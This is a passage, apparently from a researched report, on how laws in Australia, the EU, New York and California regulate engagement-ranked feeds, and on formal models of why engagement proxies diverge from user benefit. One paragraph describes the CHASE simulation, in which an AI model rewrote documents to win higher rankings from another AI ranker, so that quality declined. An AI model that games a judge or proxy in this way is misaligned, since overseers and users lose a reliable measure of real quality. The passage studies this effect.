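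The choice is for people over 16. Australia already bars younger children from having accounts on many social media platforms. The Australian Government's *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools* explains that the country now identifies those platforms partly by their use of recommender systems and endless feeds.

The draft shows how hard it is to define a harmful feed. Under its definitions, a service had a "recommender feature" if it could select and display material using any information associated with a user's account. Read literally, this definition covers the use of a list of accounts the user follows, so even a chronological feed might qualify. An "endless-feed feature" included any feed that adds posts when the user reaches the end, regardless of how the posts are ordered. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so these definitions may not match the final law.

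#### The duty behind the choice

The law also requires online services to look for and reduce foreseeable risks. The draft required companies to assess risks in writing at least once a year, and again before any change that could add new ones. A large increase in the weight on replies could be such a change. The companies' duty extended only to what was "reasonably practicable", which takes account of cost as well as the likelihood and severity of harm.

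The government's case for the duty includes a review's conclusion that the duty would help counteract companies' commercial incentive to maximise engagement (Office of Impact Analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, 2026). The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above A$2.184 billion. Individuals and groups can also sue, a right that the Greens obtained in return for their votes (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026).

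The Australian duty covers fewer kinds of harm than the EU's. According to an analysis by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the draft focused on harmful content and conduct and was unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights. If a ranking made the political posts in a feed angrier without promoting seriously harmful material, an EU regulator would therefore have a clearer basis for acting than an Australian one.

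### New York and California: "addictive feeds" for minors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or prioritises users' posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device, whether or not anyone has shown the feed to be addictive. Unlike the Australian draft, the law makes an exception for posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

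A feed of nature videos would therefore count as addictive if it were picked from a teenager's viewing history, but a list of the country's most popular arguments would not. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general, Letitia James, published proposed rules in September 2025.

California passed a similar law, SB 976, the same year. At first, its restrictions apply only to users the platform knows are minors. Under the statute, platforms must apply them from January 1, 2027 to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult.

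NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. The Supreme Court had held, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards for content. But the Court left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block California's restriction on feeds. It held that whether the restriction is lawful depends on how each algorithm works, so the trade group NetChoice could not challenge it on behalf of all its members at once. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own challenges in November 2025.

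A feed's objective may affect how much constitutional protection it gets. A company that ranks posts partly by the credibility of their sources can argue that it is making editorial judgments. That argument is harder to make for a company whose system only predicts what each user will click.

### Verdicts and settlements

US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over harm tend to focus on the service's design. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in such a case. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes the verdict as finding that the companies had designed platforms dangerous for young people.

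The jury decided one young woman's negligence claims. Its verdict does not make ranking by engagement illegal, and other juries can reach different conclusions. The case also concerned the platforms' overall design, so the verdict does not show how much harm came from the choice of posts and how much from features such as endless scrolling.

Later in the year, Rintoul reports, Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by US states and territories that Facebook and Instagram had harmed children. According to Information Age, states had accused Meta of targeting young users with features designed to keep them engaged, even when the content was harmful. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether those claims were true, but the settlement still gives other companies a financial reason to reconsider objectives based on time or engagement.

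### How much each technique changes

| Legal technique | Example | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU, Article 27 | The whole formula |
| An alternative feed | EU, Article 38 | The formula for people who do not switch, and how to rank without profiling |
| A choice of default | Australia | The formula for people who keep recommendations, and perhaps the order of followed posts |
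| A ban for some users | New York and California | The formula for adults and for minors whose parents consent |
| Duties and liability for harm | EU risk rules, Australia, US lawsuits | The formula, at the risk of fines or damages |

How many people get a chronological feed depends heavily on how the platform presents the choice. Among 1,000 people with the preferences that YouGov found among Americans, 460 would prefer a chronological feed and 260 an algorithmic one. If they use controls as rarely as Partnership on AI's workshop estimated, a setting hidden in a menu might move 20 of them to a chronological feed. A prompt that everyone answered according to their preference would move at least the 460 who prefer one. If the chronological feed were the default and 20 people changed it, 980 would still have it, including most of the 260 who prefer an algorithm.

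These figures are only a rough guide, because people often dismiss pop-ups without reading them and may change their preferences after trying the feed. Many more people can also use the chronological feed when it is easy to find, as on X, where about a quarter of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used it.

Even if many people switch, the benefits may be modest, since switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes in the experiments on Facebook and X. Those experiments tested political effects, mainly on adults, so they cannot show whether New York's or California's rules will improve teenagers' sleep or mental health.

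### Loss of usefulness and free expression

The companies object that people use chronological feeds less. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling might be good for users, even if it is bad for revenue. A fall in use doesn't show whether users are better off, because they might leave sooner after breaking a habit or after failing to find anything interesting. TikTok users would probably lose the most, because they come largely for videos by strangers. The Liberal Party adds that thousands of small businesses rely on recommendations to find customers.

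Australia's two options also leave out many feeds that fall between them. For example, someone might want to see posts from strangers, ranked by survey answers or a written request instead of by replies and viewing time. Platforms can still offer such a feed, but the announced choice does not require them to.

The main free-expression objection is that companies will remove lawful posts to avoid fines. The US ambassador to Australia, David Brat, said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" would have this effect, and the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship". According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the responsible department is also concerned that services might moderate more strictly than intended, and its answer is to give companies clear guidance.

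The government also gave up the minister's power to add new categories of harmful content, so only Parliament can now add them (The Queenslander, *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the feed choice was about "giving people control" rather than giving it to the government.

That defence works better for the feed choice than for the wider duty. Choosing to see only followed accounts removes no posts from the platform, and users can switch back. It reduces the audience for writers with few followers, though, because they depend on recommendations to reach strangers. The duty to prevent harm gives companies a stronger reason to remove posts, because they can be fined for leaving up something harmful, while the people who would have read a wrongly removed post may never know it existed.

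## Why measured behaviour and real benefit come apart

A company that stops optimising clicks, minutes and replies needs something else it can measure, which will also be a proxy for benefit. The table compares the proxies that platforms and researchers have tried. The "who gains" column is partly a judgement, because few experiments measure benefit directly.

| Case | Good means | Data | Formula | Who gains | Best evidence of effect |
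|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | An accurately predicted rating | Star ratings | Lowest RMSE | Viewers, if accuracy improves the suggestions | Error fell by 10%, but Netflix did not use the winning entry |
| YouTube | Time spent watching, later also satisfaction | Clicks, minutes, surveys | Clicks weighted by minutes | Viewers who dislike clickbait, and YouTube | Hosseinmardi and colleagues: suggestions led to less partisan viewing than people's own choices |
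| TikTok and Kuaishou | Time in the app and return visits | Playing time, likes, comments | Weighted sum | The platform, and viewers who enjoy the videos | Zhan and colleagues: correcting for length raised watch time by 0.75% but not likes |
| Facebook, 2018 | Interaction between people | Comments, reactions, reshares | Points × probability × closeness | People with talkative friends, and provocative publishers | 2020 experiments: a chronological feed did not significantly change polarization |
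| X | Many predicted reactions | Replies, likes, link copies, reports | Weighted sum | Writers whose posts get replies | Gauthier and colleagues: switching the ranking on moved opinions 0.12 SD to the right |
| Spotify podcasts | A lasting habit | Plays and later listening | Chance of a play × extra later listening | Spotify, and listeners who find a show they keep | Maystre and colleagues: listening from recommendations rose by 81% |
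| Community Notes | Agreement between opposing raters | Helpfulness ratings | Note's score after removing viewpoint | Readers of misleading posts | Studies cited by Laprevotte: 45% to 62% fewer reshares |
| Prosocial feeds | Constructive or balanced content | Text scores, lists of news outlets | Five different rankers | Perhaps society, more than the user | Stray and colleagues: polarization fell by 0.027 SD |
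| Written requests | A match with what the user asked for | Requests and past behaviour | Usual score + weight × match | People who use the controls | Carroll and colleagues: 19 film fans were more satisfied |

In several rows of the table, the proxy improved more clearly than anything users care about. According to Said and colleagues, Konstan and Riedl observed around 2011 that even for star ratings, small reductions in error did not lead to meaningful improvements for users. Formal models help explain why such different formulas have the same weakness.

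### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives an example in which a designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, so the total benefit is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being and variety are hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

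Suppose revenue and quality start at 2 each, and variety and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. At first the system can raise revenue and quality while lowering the other two only a little, and the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. If the system keeps raising revenue and quality, they end at 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the proxy, the sum of revenue and quality, has risen from 4 to 14.1.

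The same rise and fall occurs no matter which of the four the designer leaves out. A proxy can therefore do well in early tests and cause harm later, once the system has optimised it much further.

### An impulsive side and a reflective side

Suppose each video a person watches takes time they could have spent on another activity worth 1 point to them. On one feed, they watch five videos worth 3 points each, a net gain of 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. On another, they watch twenty videos worth 0.5 points each, a net loss of 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10. A system that maximises the number of videos watched picks the second feed.

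*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side to explain how a person can keep watching videos for too long. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability *p*, the user goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to leave. After each video, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to the user but still take up time.

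If *v* is the average value of a video while the user wants more, and *W* is the value of the other activity, then

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* "span" and *p* "moreishness", after snacks that are hard to stop eating. The table below uses *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

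| Content | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 4/5 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

The platform observes only the number of videos watched. When that number rises from five to nine, the user's benefit may have fallen to 6 or risen to 18, and the platform cannot tell which. Even a company with no interest in advertising would have this problem, since in the model the platform wants to make its users happy and treats long sessions as a sign that it has succeeded.

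If *p* rises above 10/11, the user's reflective side expects a net loss and stops opening the app, so viewing drops from fifteen videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. The feed that leaves its user 10 points worse off could not last under these assumptions. It could last only if the user misjudged what a visit would be like, for example by opening the app to watch three videos and then watching twenty.

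Engagement can also be misleading when the user has no impulsive side. Someone who wants to mend a bicycle might watch two clear videos worth 6 points each, or a slow series of eight worth 2 points each. After deducting 1 point per video, the net gain is 10 for the two clear videos and 8 for the series, even though the series gets four times as many views. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it is either more moreish or, as in this example, has a longer span and a lower value per item.

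These are theorems about a hypothetical user, but a platform could run checks based on them. If satisfaction in surveys rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. Another warning sign is that sessions get longer while fewer people open the app.

### Popular and niche tastes

A system can also serve people badly because it never learns what they like. Suppose 80% of new users prefer popular videos and 20% prefer niche ones, and the platform doesn't yet know which group each user belongs to. A popular video is worth 2 points to the majority and 1 to the minority, while a niche video is worth 10 to the minority. The first screen has room for two videos.

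| First screen | Majority who watch something | Minority who watch something | All users who watch something | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular videos | 90% | 70% | 86% | 1.58 |
| One of each | 80% | 90% | 82% | 3.08 |

If the platform maximises today's views, it shows two popular videos. Most of the minority watch one, because it's better than nothing, and the platform counts each of those views as a success. It gets no sign that these people would have liked something else much more.

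The mixed screen lowers engagement by four percentage points, but it lets the platform learn people's tastes from their choices. If the platform then shows everyone two videos of the kind they prefer, and 95% of the minority now watch, overall engagement rises to 91% and average benefit to 3.34.

Mathematical and numerical analysis of a model with a popular-taste majority and a niche minority supports this remedy. Maximising engagement signals can lose much of the possible benefit, while starting with a mix comes close to the maximum for both benefit and engagement, provided the platform gives enough weight to the future. Such a platform could choose the mix for the sake of engagement alone, without measuring benefit, so much of the loss in this case comes from short-sightedness. But the model has only two kinds of taste, and it assumes that people's choices reveal which kind they have.

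### Temptation and the alternatives to watching

What a recommendation is worth also depends on what the person would otherwise do. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every option two values: enrichment *u*, the real benefit of consuming it, and temptation *v*, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest

choice score = λ*u* + (1 − λ)*v*

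where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user puts on enrichment when choosing. The invented example below uses λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Popular science video | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Celebrity gossip | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |
| Off the platform: online gambling | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Off the platform: revising for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

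If the alternative is gambling, a user who is recommended the lecture will gamble instead and get no benefit. If recommended the popular science video, the same user would watch it and get a benefit of 5. Adding gossip to the list alongside the video cuts the benefit to 1, because the user then picks gossip. In standard models, an extra suggestion does no harm because people can ignore it.

If the alternative is revision, the lecture becomes the better recommendation. The user skips it and goes back to revising, which gives a benefit of 9, while the popular science video would have kept them on the platform for a benefit of 5. The two alternatives have the same choice score, so the platform cannot tell from clicks which one the user gave up.

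Anwar and colleagues prove that the best rule is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user gets from the alternative if they turn the item down. The proof assumes that the platform knows every value except which alternative is available at the moment. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the rule still beat ranking by clicks or by ratings when the system had to estimate the values. Another test used real film ratings from MovieLens but simulated clicks, so nobody has yet shown that the method helps people on a live service. The method suits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where people read a post almost as soon as they see it.

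Sometimes it is best to recommend nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, subtract the burden of travel from the enjoyment of an outing. If a restaurant across town is worth 10 points and the journey takes away 7, the gain is 3, which is less than the gain of 5 from a local café worth 6 with a walk that takes away 1. One of their rules makes a suggestion only if the person is likely enough to benefit overall. They tested this rule on simulated travellers.

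### Inferring benefit from return visits

If people return to a service because it was useful, the timing of their visits may reveal something that clicks do not. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper by researchers at Meta, assume that each visit makes another more likely in two ways. An impulsive pull fades quickly, while the effect of real benefit lasts longer. The expected rate of visits at time *t* is

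*μ* + Σ [*a*₁*b*₁*e*^(−*b*₁*s*) + *a*₂*b*₂*e*^(−*b*₂*s*)]

Here *μ* is the person's usual rate, the sum covers their past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the numbers of extra visits that impulse and benefit eventually cause, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are how fast the two effects fade.

Suppose impulse and benefit each eventually cause 0.4 extra visits, but the effect of impulse fades at a rate of 1 per day and the effect of benefit at 0.1 per day. After one day, impulse adds 0.15 visits a day and benefit 0.04. After a week, impulse adds only 0.0004 visits a day, while benefit still adds 0.02. Someone who comes back a week later is therefore much more likely to have found the earlier visit useful.

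Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits can separate the two effects. They then do so with synthetic data they generated to fit their model. The model leaves out long-term addiction, so a person who has checked an app compulsively for years would look like one who benefits from it. The same doubt applies to Netflix's use of retention.

### When recommendations change what people want

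All the models so far assume that the user's tastes stay the same. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), each recommendation makes the recommended item more appealing to that user later. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of clicking on a football video and the same chance of clicking on a cookery video, and each football video raises their chance of clicking on football by one percentage point. After twenty football videos, that chance is 30%. The system's records now show a preference for football, and an accuracy test would count this as a success.

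Users can also adapt on purpose. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates people who change how readily they click. The platform did best when users kept clicking at a fixed rate, but users generally did best when they cut back adaptively. They did worst when they cut back so far that they hardly clicked.

Both results come from models. A field experiment shows that the loop between behaviour and recommendations exists, but not that it changes tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed by boosting videos, between 1 and 5 a.m., in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

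Luo and colleagues attribute the extra viewing to the recommender. In their account, it had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, and it showed them more once the reminders revealed their existing interest. The extra viewing could mean better recommendations, less sleep or both, and it is impossible to tell which from usage figures. Kleinberg and colleagues' model treats a break reminder as a dull item that gives the user's reflective side a chance to leave, but these reminder videos were evidently not dull.

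An older experiment, MusicLab, tested the effect of showing people what is popular. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026), participants chose from songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but their popularity varied widely between identical runs, and a separate group's judgments of the songs' quality predicted success poorly.

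Lerman argues that loops like this, together with a tendency to learn people's fastest and most emotional reactions, help explain political polarization and poor mental health among teenagers. Lerman presents no new evidence for this theory, and experiments give it mixed support. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings towards the other party by moving hostile posts in their feeds, but in another experiment, three months without Facebook's ranking had no significant effect on polarization.

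### Creators make what the score rewards

BuzzFeed and several political parties said they had felt pressure to suit Facebook's ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this pressure as a game between creators. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but users stop watching if the tricks outweigh the benefit.

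In a simplified version, a video's benefit to the viewer is 1 + quality − tricks, its engagement score is quality + tricks, and tricks take no effort to add. A creator who makes a video of quality 2 can add up to 3 units of tricks before viewers leave, which raises the score to 5 and reduces the benefit to zero. Without tricks, the same video would give viewers a benefit of 3 but score only 2, so it would lose to the version with tricks. If the platform picked videos at random, creators would have little reason to make any effort, but even a video with no quality and no tricks would give viewers a benefit of 1.

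Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, once creators have responded. They also find that better videos contain more tricks, because higher quality lets a creator add more of them. They found this correlation in Twitter data, but did not test whether users there would be better off with random recommendations.

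A platform may also have a reason to show people things they don't much want. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a larger audience as a reward that encourages creators to work harder. Suppose a platform shows a video to 1,000 people who each lose 0.2 points by watching it, 200 in total. If the larger audience leads the creator to make videos worth 0.1 points more to each of 5,000 fans, the fans gain 500. Chen and colleagues find that such recommendations can be part of the best policy for an advertising-funded platform. When advertising earns more per view, the platform in their model pays good creators more money and relies less on unwanted recommendations.

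There is less evidence from real creators. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Reddit in which anonymous users responded strongly to attention even when they had little prospect of money or reputation. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) cites research finding that YouTube creators change their work to suit an algorithm they cannot see. Neither finding shows how much better or worse the content becomes.

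*CHASE* (2026) measured document quality in a simulation with three AI models. One repeatedly rewrote documents so that a second would rank them higher, and a third judged their quality. Across six subject areas, the features that the ranker rewarded became less predictive of quality. The paper cautions that real search or recommendation systems may not behave the same way.

### The case for engagement

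Engagement data is far more plentiful than survey answers. It is also fairly hard to fake on a large scale because doing so requires running many accounts that behave like people, though Haroon and colleagues showed with automated YouTube accounts that this is possible.

Engagement is also often a good guide to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it is nearly optimal for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose moreishness, *p*, is never above 0.1, every video is worth between 2.9 and 3.1 points, and the best feed for the user lasts five videos. By their formula, a user shown the most engaging feed instead of the best one loses less than 1.4 of about 10 possible points. A catalogue of recipes or repair guides may come close to these conditions.

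Better recommendations can raise engagement because they are more useful. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) accompanies an experiment at Netflix with a model in which a weak recommender often recommends a popular title by default. In the model, a better recommender more often finds the title that suits the viewer best, so more people watch something. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings gave shoppers substantially more consumer surplus (value beyond the price paid) than a single bestseller list for everyone, though some shoppers gained more than others.

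Even tempting recommendations can help people if they keep them from something worse. When Anwar and colleagues simulated a platform whose items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks benefited users more than ranking by ratings, because the high-rated items were often too dull to draw people away from those alternatives. Feeds that follow stated preferences could have the same problem.

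Replacing engagement means deciding what to value instead. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) presents a model, built on Twitter, that estimates a post's value to a user from several kinds of behaviour. The designer of such a model first has to define "value". Similarly, someone has to decide which divides matter for a bridging ranker, or what well-being means for a feed that promotes it. Optimising engagement also requires judgement, because staff choose which behaviours count and by how much, as X did when it gave a reply ten times the weight of a like. But engagement seems to leave these decisions to users, which may be part of why companies prefer it.
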